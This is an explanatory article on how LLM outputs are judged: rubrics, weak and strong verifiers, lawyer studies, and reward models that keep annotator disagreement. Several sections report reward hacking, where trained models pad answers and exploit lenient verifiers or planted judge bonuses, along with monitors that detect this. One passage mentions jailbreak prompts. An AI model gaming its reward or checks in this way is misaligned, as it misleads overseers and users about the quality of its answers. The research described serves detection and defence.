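Suppose annotators use a rubric to compare two answers to the question about a gold or silver necklace. The long answer covers every topic but also says that sterling silver never tarnishes, while the short one says only that the choice depends on the person.

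| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests considering what the recipient already wears | 4 | Yes | No |
| Compares the cost of the metals | 3 | Yes | No |
| Compares how much care they need | 2 | Yes | No |
| Makes a false claim about either metal | −3 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 9/12 = 0.75 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

The long answer wins easily despite its error, but any penalty above 9 for the false claim would reverse the result. With a weight of −20, for example, the long answer would score 9/29 (0.31) and the short answer 20/29 (0.69). Two people could agree about every yes and no in this table and still disagree about which answer is better if they weighted the false claim differently.

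### When a verifier gives too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to score well on medical and scientific rubrics, using a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) in some training runs and a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. To find the verifiers' mistakes, they had a panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) apply the same rubrics to the same responses. In a preliminary test, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

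Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier newly credited, meaning that it accepted them now but hadn't at the previous check. The exploitation rate is

(weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 8, the rate is 40%.

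Under the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the model showed a similar rise in medicine. Under the strong verifier, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

A high rate doesn't by itself show that the model learned to exploit the verifier. The model writes a new response at each check, so a verifier that makes random mistakes will newly credit some criteria by accident. The rate can also rise because the model has fewer real improvements left to make. The medical model's score on HealthBench, an outside test whose rubrics physicians wrote, is better evidence. With the weak verifier, it rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450, even as the weak verifier's own scores kept rising. With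 the strong verifier, it reached 0.316 by step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of failure. One of the medical criteria asks the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A verifier could wrongly credit it in any of these ways:

- **Partial credit (36.0% of cases).** The response gives the comparison but doesn't mention dilution.
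- **Treating something implied as stated (34.6%).** The response mentions dilution, and the verifier infers a comparison that the response never makes.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The response only says that blood changes during pregnancy, and the verifier accepts this because the topic is right.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. But GPT-5.4 diagnosed the errors after serving on the panel whose judgments defined them as errors, so the classification assumes that the panel was right. Some cases may be differences of interpretation, since people can disagree about whether a response has explained something that it strongly implies. The researchers had to settle one such question by telling the verifiers that a response doesn't need to mention every example a criterion lists after "such as" or "including".

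They also compared the models with medical and scientific experts, who had labelled about 3,200 criteria in each subject as passed or failed. The measure was macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal importance and has a maximum of 100. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. The strong verifier scored 80.2 and 80.1, and the weak one 76.3 and 74.5. The experts' labels therefore support trusting the panel over the weak verifier, but give little reason to trust it over the strong one. The labels were also for responses from older GPT-4 models, which nobody had trained to satisfy these verifiers.

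### Opposite verdicts from the same models

Even a perfect verifier can only apply the rubric it receives. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore compared the original model with the medical model trained under the strong verifier, using 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of responses twice, preferring the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric and the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

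The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics, which came from an automatically generated collection, help explain the conflict. Criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of their weight, and criteria that reward being correct or avoiding faults made up only 8.6%. During training, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Responses met 27.6% of the criteria for containing something before training and 42.5% after, but the share they met of the criteria for being correct or avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

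Mahmoud and colleagues treat the verdict reached without the rubric as closer to real quality, and so describe the result as reward hacking. But the judges in the "rubric-free" condition also had a written standard. Their instructions listed the first five qualities in the table, described what various scores meant and asked for an overall rating. The instructions also required a response with many items and several errors to score below a shorter one that is fully accurate. The experiment therefore compares two written standards, one that mainly rewards coverage and one that penalises padding and errors. The same three models reached both verdicts, so the reversal comes from the instructions, not the judges' ability.

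Factual errors are the best reason to side with the original model, since a false medical claim is a fault by almost any standard. On the panel's scale, a 5 for factual correctness means one or two minor errors and a 3 means three or four, so the trained model's responses seem to contain more of them. However, no physician checked the claims, and the three models may share mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that responses meeting more of the coverage criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The longer responses may contain more errors only because they say more. Neither verdict shows whether the extra true statements make up for the extra false ones, which depends on what the statements are and what the patient needs.

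The conflict was weaker on HealthBench, where correctness and avoiding faults account for 22.5% of the weight. Among prompts where both methods produced a clear winner, they agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% in the main experiment. The overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. A better-balanced rubric may explain this, but the trained model's responses to the HealthBench prompts had also lengthened less.

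### Do lawyers judge better without a rubric?

No person compared the two medical models' responses. For legal work, Yang and colleagues had people use both methods. Their dataset, JudgmentBench, contains judgments by 51 lawyers, with a median of 10 years' experience, on 30 tasks such as drafting an email to a client or analysing a court order. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents, which were meant to be excellent, good or intermediate in quality.

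For each task, a lawyer saw one document from each level. Lawyers alternated from task to task between scoring each document with a rubric written by legal experts and using comparative judgment. In comparative judgment, they chose the better of two documents overall, without a list of criteria. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

Yang and colleagues then pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task into a ranking of the three levels. They used a rank correlation to measure how well this matched the intended ranking. The correlation is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for the reverse order and 0 on average for random rankings. The mean correlation was 0.908 for comparative judgment and 0.150 for rubrics. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubrics.

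In individual comparisons, though, the lawyers preferred the document from the higher level only 66.9% of the time, and two lawyers judging the same task and levels agreed only 55.3% of the time. That agreement rate isn't directly comparable with the rates for chatbot responses, because the lawyers usually saw different documents from the same levels.

Pooling explains how such weak agreement can produce a clear ranking. If each judgment independently favours the higher level with probability 0.669, two judgments will agree 55.7% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate. Each task and pair of levels had 17 judgments on average, and a majority of 17 would favour the higher level about 93% of the time. In the pooled results, 83% to 97% of tasks had the intended order, depending on the two levels compared.

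Pooling scores from more lawyers makes the average rubric score more precise, but it doesn't help if the rubric misses the difference between quality levels. When Yang and colleagues compared documents from two levels on a single criterion, both had received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. An excellent document earned more points than an intermediate one 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

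The rubrics might still have been right and the intended order wrong. When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the average points for desired features rose from 9.4 for intermediate documents to 10.3 for excellent ones, but deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the excellent documents had a slightly lower total, 7.3 against 7.5. The rubrics deduct points for shortcomings such as invented or irrelevant material. If these deductions were fair, the excellent documents had more faults as well as more of the desired features. Deductions explain less about the lawyers' own rubric scores, since removing them hardly changed the rankings. The lawyers with at least 20 years' experience gave the intended order only weak support. They preferred the higher-level document 55.7% of the time, less than any other group, though there were only seven of them.

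### How much of the preference was about length?

Always choosing the longer document would have picked the higher-level one in 99.3% of the comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons between an excellent document and a lower-level one. The excellent document was unchanged, but Claude wrote a new version of the other that was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the original had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 1,200 words and the other had 800, the new version had about 1,600.

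The excellent document's share of the votes fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split its original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and a remaining part, Q. They assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed:

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 (before)

0.5 + Q − L = 0.437 (after)

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. The original preference exceeded chance by 20.3 percentage points, and length is linked to 13.3 of them, or about 66% (95% confidence interval, about 44% to 94%).

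Under the model, lawyers would prefer the excellent document 57% of the time if both documents were equally long. A majority of 17 lawyers would then prefer it only about 72% of the time, so the high rank correlation is probably largely due to length. Preferring longer legal documents isn't necessarily a mistake, since they may contain more useful analysis. Rewriting a document to a target length may also change its quality in other ways.

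Judges giving overall assessments favoured longer documents in the legal study and shorter responses in the medical one. Without a rubric, the judges or whoever writes their instructions still decide how much length should count.

### Who chooses the criteria?

The choice of criteria can matter more than who applies them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, including many in which the worse response is longer or looks more polished. Two annotators separately wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. LLM judges then tried to choose the better response, using either these criteria or ones they had generated themselves.

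Seven models matched the human preference labels 47% to 60% of the time when using their own criteria and 73% to 85% of the time when using the human-written criteria, a typical gain of about 27 points. On 100 of the pairs, human evaluators were also more accurate with the human-written rubrics (92%) than with rubrics written by Gemini (61%).

Some of these differences are about what a good assistant should do. One user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric required the response to point out the missing information and ask for it, and favoured a response that asked for the rate. The model-written rubric rewarded a correct calculation from an assumed rate, and favoured a response that assumed 3%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues treat the model-written rubric's result as a failure, but some users would rather have an estimate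 with a clearly stated assumption than be asked for the rate.

The human-written rubrics are also clear partly because the reviewer kept only criteria that had consensus support and removed those that seemed subjective, ambiguous or inessential. This makes a rubric easier to apply, but the rubric can't settle disagreements about the criteria the reviewer removed.

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) made a similar choice in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, which studied images rather than text. They held workshops with 27 people from three communities: blind and low-vision people in the UK, and residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. Participants discussed whether images of objects such as guide canes, sarees and drums were appropriate, and the researchers turned the participants' reasons into rubrics of yes-or-no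 criteria.

Participants disagreed on 33% of the workshop images. For example, some thought that a guide cane could have red reflective tape and others didn't, so Johnson and colleagues left tape out of the rubric. When they applied the finished rubrics by hand, they matched the majority's verdict on over 80% of the images, but they had developed the rubrics using those same images. They acknowledge that leaving out contested criteria risks reproducing dominant views.

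Some of the remaining criteria reflected what participants wanted as well as what they knew. Braille notetakers, electronic devices for reading and writing braille, commonly have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one. The blind participants preferred images with braille keyboards because these emphasised tactile culture. An image with an ordinary keyboard could be accurate but not show the device as they wanted people to see it.

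People or models must then interpret the remaining criteria. Johnson and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 300 new images and compared its decisions with a researcher's. The two agreed 98% of the time about whether a cane was white, but only 39% of the time about whether an image showed a valid arrangement of braille dots. They agreed less than half the time on about a tenth of the 48 criteria. The researcher judged that none of the 50 images of a Keralan racing boat met the whole rubric, but GPT-4o passed 17% of them.

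A rubric may also fail to separate two responses. In one RubricBench case, two answers about drinking water both met every human-written criterion. The LLM judge chose one anyway because it fitted better with "healthy hydration practices", which was not among the criteria.

### Detecting and reducing exploitation

Several 2026 studies try to detect when training begins to exploit a rubric, or to make this less likely. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no panel of judges. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it is to produce the same answers when the rubric is hidden. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. Across the four main runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and reached its best value within 100 training steps of the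 panel's peak. It could help developers decide when to stop training. But it takes answers that follow the rubric as its target, so it can't reveal that the rubric has the wrong criteria.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made exploitation easier to study by planting known biases in the reward. They added a bonus to an LLM judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself, a blessing or particular words. The score without the bonus served as the reference for quality. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation tended to start sooner when responses with the feature were also more likely to do the task well early in training.

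The researchers then built an AI agent that reads training logs and compares early responses with later ones, without access to the reference scores. The best version detected the exploitation in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six. The comparison included only runs in which exploitation occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The researchers also knew the bonus was undeserved because they had added it themselves. In ordinary training, if an agent detects that responses are getting longer, someone still has to decide whether the extra length is a fault.

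Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to reduce exploitation by randomly ignoring roughly 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They reasoned that a model would be less able to rely on a trick that satisfies one criterion if that criterion didn't always count. They scored all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores were still comparable.

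GPT-4o-mini scored responses during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, scored responses on separate benchmarks. Late in training, dropout raised the scores Sonnet gave by up to 3 percentage points on difficult HealthBench questions and up to 7 on ResearchQA, a set of research questions. For the largest model, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted but Sonnet rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2% on HealthBench and from 37.3% to 29.5% on ResearchQA, so most of this excess credit remained.

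Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. On ResearchQA, the largest model reached 67.5% without dropout, then fell to an average of 50.4% late in training. The best late average with dropout was 57.4%, so stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have worked better, provided the developers could tell when it had peaked. Dropout also can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks, such as a penalty for false claims, because it only ignores half of the existing criteria at random.

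## What changes when labels keep the disagreement?

Averaging a panel's scores or adding up a rubric turns many judgments into one number, and most preference datasets combine annotators' labels in a similar way before training starts. If half of the annotators love a response and half hate it, a reward model trained only on the combined label can't learn that the response divides people.

### Decisive scores on contested pairs

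Ideally, a reward model would score two responses far apart when nearly everyone prefers the same one, and close together when people are split. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models don't do this. They trained several on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset, and measured the gap between each model's scores for the two responses in a pair.

One model was trained to predict the combined helpfulness rating of each HelpSteer2 response, on a scale from 1 to 5. When no annotator opposed the majority on a pair of responses, the model's scores for the two differed by an average of 1.57 points. The average gap was 1.34 points, or 85% as large, when each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it, and only 0.86 points when most annotators considered the pair tied. The model therefore scored the most divisive pairs more like clear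 wins than like ties.

Training on every annotator's label instead of the combined label cut the lead on agreed pairs to 0.68 points, but Zhang and colleagues report that the model still scored contested pairs much like agreed ones. A language model trained on these scores would therefore receive almost as much reward for satisfying one side of a dispute as for writing a response everyone prefers.

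In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) found a related weakness in another reward model. For 150 pairs of responses, they asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each response. The model's predictions correlated at 0.80 with these estimates when the prompt had a single correct answer, but only at 0.57 when it allowed several. The estimates are a rough reference because they are guesses about other people's preferences.

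### A reward model that predicts a spread

Zhang and colleagues built distributional reward models, which predict a spread of human scores and not a single number. Their version for HelpSteer2 works in five steps:

1. The researchers keep every annotator's rating. If four annotators give a response 5, 5, 4 and 1, the target is a 50% chance of a 5, a 25% chance of a 4 and a 25% chance of a 1.
2. The reward model reads the prompt and response and outputs five probabilities, one for each score.
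3. Training brings these probabilities closer to the target by reducing the KL divergence between the two.
4. To choose between two responses, the researchers compare their expected scores. For the target above, the expected score is 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.75.
5. To find divisive responses, they look at how much probability the model gives to the extreme scores, 1 and 5.

MultiPref has comparisons but no ratings, so the model for that dataset predicts a mean and a variance for each response. It then calculates how likely annotators are to call the pair a tie or to prefer one response slightly or strongly.

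The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well each model detected strongly contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen pair that annotators agreed on. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. For ordinary reward models, the researchers treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as the sign of disagreement.

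On MultiPref, AUROC for detecting disagreement rose from 0.458 with the best ordinary model to 0.615 with the distributional one. On HelpSteer2, it rose from 0.489 to 0.648. The ordinary models did no better than guessing, so the size of their score gaps was not useful for detecting disagreement.

The distributional models are still weak detectors of contested pairs. A model with an AUROC of 0.615 ranks the wrong pair as more contested almost four times in ten. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are strongly contested, so a test set of 500 pairs would contain roughly 55, which gives each AUROC a margin of error of about 0.08. The best detector on HelpSteer2 was also slightly worse than the best ordinary model at predicting which response annotators preferred (65.9% against 68.3%).

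Zhang and colleagues then used the HelpSteer2 model to find divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores chatbots. They read the 50 prompts that the model rated most divisive. In 21 of them, the dispute was about whether to comply or refuse, and eight were underspecified. The judge favoured the complying response in every dispute about refusal, and chatbots that asked the user to clarify an underspecified prompt lost in five of six cases. So the judge clearly favoured one side on questions that divide people. The researchers didn't report how many such disputes a random sample of prompts would contain.

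### Inferring one hidden label

Another family of methods treats disagreement as measurement error. They assume that each item has one true, unobserved label and that annotators report it with different error rates. The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the original method in 1979.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this idea to preference pairs:

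1. They convert each judgment to "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". The calculation then needs a starting guess about the true labels, such as the majority vote.
2. For each annotator, they estimate how often that person gives each label when the true label is A, B or a tie.
3. They use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each true label for every pair.
4. They repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.
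5. They keep the most probable label for each pair and discard the pairs whose most probable label is a tie.
6. They give the remaining pairs more weight in training when reliable annotators agree about them.

Suppose A and B are equally likely to be better and nobody declares a tie. Two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. The odds in favour of A are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.1/0.9) = 0.25, so A has only a 20% chance of being better, even though two of the three annotators chose it.

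On MultiPref, the method raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, which removed many contested pairs. The contested pairs that remain still get substantial weight. The researchers' formula gives a weight of 0.51 to a 3–2 vote among equally reliable annotators and 0.88 to a unanimous vote.

Models trained on the adjusted MultiPref labels usually did better on automatic benchmarks. With one common training method, a Llama model's win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, although a Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. As with Adv-RM's training pairs, these gains don't show that the labels are true. Some of the reliability estimates are also doubtful. Most MultiPref annotators with very low reliability scores got them because they had labelled too few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone whose rating was listed first as one person,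 everyone whose rating was listed second as another, and so on.

The method works best when annotators are trying to report the same fact and make independent mistakes, and it fails when they have different tastes. For example, 70% of annotators might always prefer lists and 30% always prefer prose, though all of them read carefully. On pairs that differ only in format, the calculation would probably treat the majority's taste as the truth and the prose readers as unreliable. A 7–3 split could then look almost unanimous, because the three dissenting votes carry so little weight.

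It can also fail when annotators share a mistake. If most of them accept a confident false claim, the annotator who checks it will seem unreliable. Huang and colleagues say their hidden preference "is not intended to force a single objectively correct answer", but training still uses one winner for each pair.

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) also assumes a hidden label but keeps the probabilities when scoring AI systems. A response with an 80% chance of being correct earns 0.8 of a point. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot responses, annotators were unanimous only 16.6% of the time. When the researchers left out some of these annotators, the ranking based on probabilities changed less than the ranking by majority vote. On a dataset of abusive conversations, where annotators were unanimous 78.4% of the time, all the methods they compared ranked the systems the same way.

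These probabilities describe confidence about a hidden label, not the spread of opinion. If 100 annotators are each right 60% of the time and vote 60–40 for A, the odds in favour of A are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The method therefore gives A a probability above 99.9%, even though 40 people chose B. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that models like theirs can "obscure genuine minority perspectives" if researchers misapply them.

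### Soft labels and their limits

The simplest way to keep the disagreement is to train on soft labels, which record each answer's share of the votes. If seven of ten annotators choose A and three choose B, the label is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when annotators have good reasons to disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one.

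Singh and colleagues compared soft labels with majority labels on three classification tasks: logical relations between sentences, politeness and images. Soft labels brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' distributions without a significant loss of accuracy. They report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but the reductions calculated from their figures for the three tasks are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. They didn't test reward models.

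*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that soft labels lose information in a Bradley–Terry reward model. The model can represent disagreement only by bringing two scores closer together. Annotators could split 50–50 over two nearly identical poems, and also over two poems that each have passionate admirers. In both cases, the model would give the two poems equal scores.

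Predicting a mean and a variance for each response doesn't fully solve this if the data contain only comparisons. Under such a model, the probability that people prefer A to B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where μ is a response's mean score, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal curve. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 predict that 76% of people will choose A. So do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. Comparisons alone therefore can't fix the size of the spread.

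Fang and colleagues prove that two quality thresholds are enough to determine the scale of the spread. Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 4. If a response has an 84% chance of clearing the lower one and a 16% chance of clearing the higher one, its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 1. With chances of 69% and 31%, the mean is still 3 but the standard deviation is 2. Preference datasets rarely include judgments of whether a response clears a threshold, so the researchers took them from other reward models and LLM judges. The scale therefore depends on those models as well as on people.

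Comparisons also leave out how strongly each person prefers one response over another. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

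Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers each high-income user's benefit by 1 unit and raises each low-income user's by 20. If 80% of users have high incomes, the average benefit is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, yet 80% of the votes go against mentioning it.

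A normal curve also has only one peak, so it can't show raters split into two groups. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 24% of HelpSteer2 responses had received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. Their reward model doesn't assume a shape for the distribution in advance. It refines random noise into a score over several steps. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can gather around more than one value. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes another model that can predict several peaks.

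Wang and colleagues compared their model's scores with repeated human ratings. The predicted helpfulness ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points on a five-point scale to match the human ones, compared with 1.03 points for a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response. The model predicted separate peaks for 63% of the responses that had both low and high ratings, but also for 38% of those whose ratings differed by at most one point.

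### Choosing a jury

A spread of labels shows how many people object to a response but not who they are. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) introduces a model for detecting toxic comments that predicts how each annotator would judge a new comment. The model learns from the text, the annotator's past labels and background information such as gender and political affiliation.

The person deploying the system then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws many juries that fit this description from the pool of annotators, predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of these averages. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict.

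Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict how individual annotators would rate a comment's toxicity. They used about 108,000 comments, each with labels from five of 17,280 annotators. Two annotators disagreed about whether a comment was toxic 35.9% of the time. When 18 online community moderators chose juries, the groups of annotators whose predicted ratings decide the classification, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individual jurors were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model that predicted one combined rating for everyone.

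The method needs background information that many preference datasets lack. It also predicts what people would say, often from only about 20 labels per annotator. A jury can therefore misrepresent the group it was meant to include.

### When half the annotators give a 5 and half give a 1

Consider two responses to a request for a comic poem. Half of the annotators give response X a 5 and half give it a 1. Everyone gives response Y a 3. The methods treat X very differently:

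| Method | Prediction for X | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3 | Nobody gave it a 3, and it looks the same as Y |
| Bradley–Terry with soft labels | Equal to Y | A divisive poem looks the same as a mediocre one |
| One hidden label | Good or bad, depending on whom the method trusts | Half of the annotators count as mistaken |
| Mean and variance | Mean 3, standard deviation 2 | The curve puts 38% of ratings between 2 and 4, where there are none |
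| Five probabilities | 50% for a 5 and 50% for a 1 | It doesn't identify who belongs to each half |
| Jury | Anything from 1 to 5 | Someone has to choose the jury |

Suppose an ordinary reward model gives X a score of 4.8, which makes X a candidate exploit. If the standard is the average rating, the model overrates X by 1.8 points. If the standard is a majority vote on whether X is good, there is no majority, and one more annotator could decide whether X is an exploit.

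If the standard is the full spread of opinion, a model errs when it misstates that spread. In this case, half the annotators rate X a 5 and half rate it a 1. A model that predicts a 5 from 90% of people and a 1 from the other 10% overrates X, because it overstates the share of 5s by 40 percentage points. A model that predicts a 3 from everyone gets the average right but matches nobody's opinion. Measured by the average distance the predicted ratings would have to move to match the actual ones, the second model's error is 2 points and the first model's is 1.6.

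A response can also be overrated for one group and not for another. For group g, the test for a pair of responses becomes

r(A) > r(B), while q_g(A) < q_g(B),

where q_g is quality by that group's standard. The score of 4.8 is about right for the people who love X and 3.8 points too high for those who hate it.

In a dataset from Anthropic, some labels record which response was more helpful and others record which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on these labels with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response above a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. These high-scoring harmful responses are exploits by the harmlessness standard, but many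 may not be by the helpfulness standard, because they do what the user asked.

A researcher has to specify the group before looking at the votes. Otherwise, any response that someone dislikes counts as an exploit for the group of people who disliked it. Gibberish is still an exploit by every definition here, because everyone who wanted a poem would give it a 1.

### Are there enough labels?

A few labels per response give a poor estimate of how much people disagree. If people are evenly divided, the estimated share who like a response has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points even with 25 annotators, and about 10 with 100. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes a dataset with 25 ratings per response, so covering only 750 responses took 18,750 ratings.

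Soft labels built from only a few votes can also be a poor training target. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained image classifiers on 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image. Models shown one vote at a time, in rotation, generally predicted the full distribution of human votes better than models trained on each label's share of the votes. The advantage was greater for images whose small sample of votes was further from the full distribution. The two approaches did equally well when trained on the full distributions. The experiment used only five training runs per setting and didn't involve reward models.

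A reward model can partly make up for sparse labels by learning from similar cases. With four votes on each of a thousand poems, for example, it can learn that poems tend to divide people, even though four votes reveal little about any one poem. Such learning helps least with candidate exploits, because optimisation often produces responses unlike those in the training data.

Padmakumar and colleagues used a language model as a cheap substitute for human annotators. It judged each training pair ten times, and they trained the reward model to score the two responses further apart when those judgments agreed. For prompts with several acceptable answers, the reward model's correlation with people's estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. The researchers caution that evidence is mixed on whether language models can imitate the variety of human preferences.

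### Is the spread really opinion?

A dataset that keeps every label also keeps the annotators' mistakes. Unless annotators answer the same question twice, an even split looks the same whether they guessed at random or half of them firmly held each view. If seven of ten annotators approve a response because they overlook an invented citation, a soft label of 0.7 records their votes accurately but overstates the response's quality. Methods that infer a hidden label have an advantage here, provided they give more weight to the careful annotators.

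A predicted spread can also reflect the model's own uncertainty. Siththaranjan and colleagues intend their predicted spread to represent hidden context, which would remain even with unlimited data. Wang and colleagues trained their model on one set of scores per example rather than repeated ratings, so some of its peaks may come from uncertainty about the score. That could explain why it often predicts separate peaks where people roughly agree.

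### Training still needs one decision

Even a perfect prediction of the spread of ratings doesn't determine which poem a chatbot should give. Poems X and Y have the same average rating, so someone has to pick another rule for choosing between them.

Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the average score, which would give X a 2.2 and Y a 3. Using this rule to choose among several responses improved accuracy on two benchmarks by less than 0.4 percentage points. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the lowest 1% of its predicted distribution, which would give X a 1 and leave Y at 3. With one of their models, this rule cut the rate at which harmful responses outscored safe ones from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

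Scoring by the lowest 1% gives a small minority a veto. That may be sensible when the minority has noticed a danger, but for comic poems it would favour writing that nobody dislikes over writing that many people love. Averaging a jury's scores could lead to the opposite choice. If nine of twelve jurors love X and three hate it, X averages 4 and beats Y.

Gordon and colleagues think whoever builds the system is responsible for making this choice explicit. A researcher who wants to call X an exploit has the same responsibility, because the ratings support that verdict only if the 1s count for more than the 5s.

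## How much evidence does a confirmed exploit need?

A researcher might count a candidate exploit as bad if nearly everyone who might have written the prompt would reject it in favour of a barely acceptable answer. The researcher still has to decide how many people to ask and how many of them must reject it. Three votes may be informative about a single suspicious response, but a search produces hundreds of candidates, and some of them will lose a vote by chance.

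### A thousand candidates

Suppose a search finds 1,000 candidates. People are evenly divided over 900 of them, and 95% of people reject each of the other 100. Three annotators judge every candidate, and the researcher confirms those that at least two reject.

A bad candidate passes this test with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 = 0.993, so the researcher confirms about 99 of the 100. A contested candidate passes half of the time, so the researcher also confirms about 450 of those. Only 18% of the confirmed exploits are bad. Stricter rules do better:

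| Annotators who must reject | Bad candidates confirmed (of 100) | Contested candidates confirmed (of 900) | Share of confirmed exploits that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 99 | 450 | 18% |
| 3 of 3 | 86 | 113 | 43% |
| 5 of 5 | 77 | 28 | 73% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 91 | 10 | 90% |
| At least 18 of 20 | 92 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |

Requiring all five annotators to agree misses 23 of the bad candidates, because a single dissenter prevents a response from being confirmed. A larger panel that allows one or two dissenters finds more of the bad candidates and confirms fewer of the contested ones.

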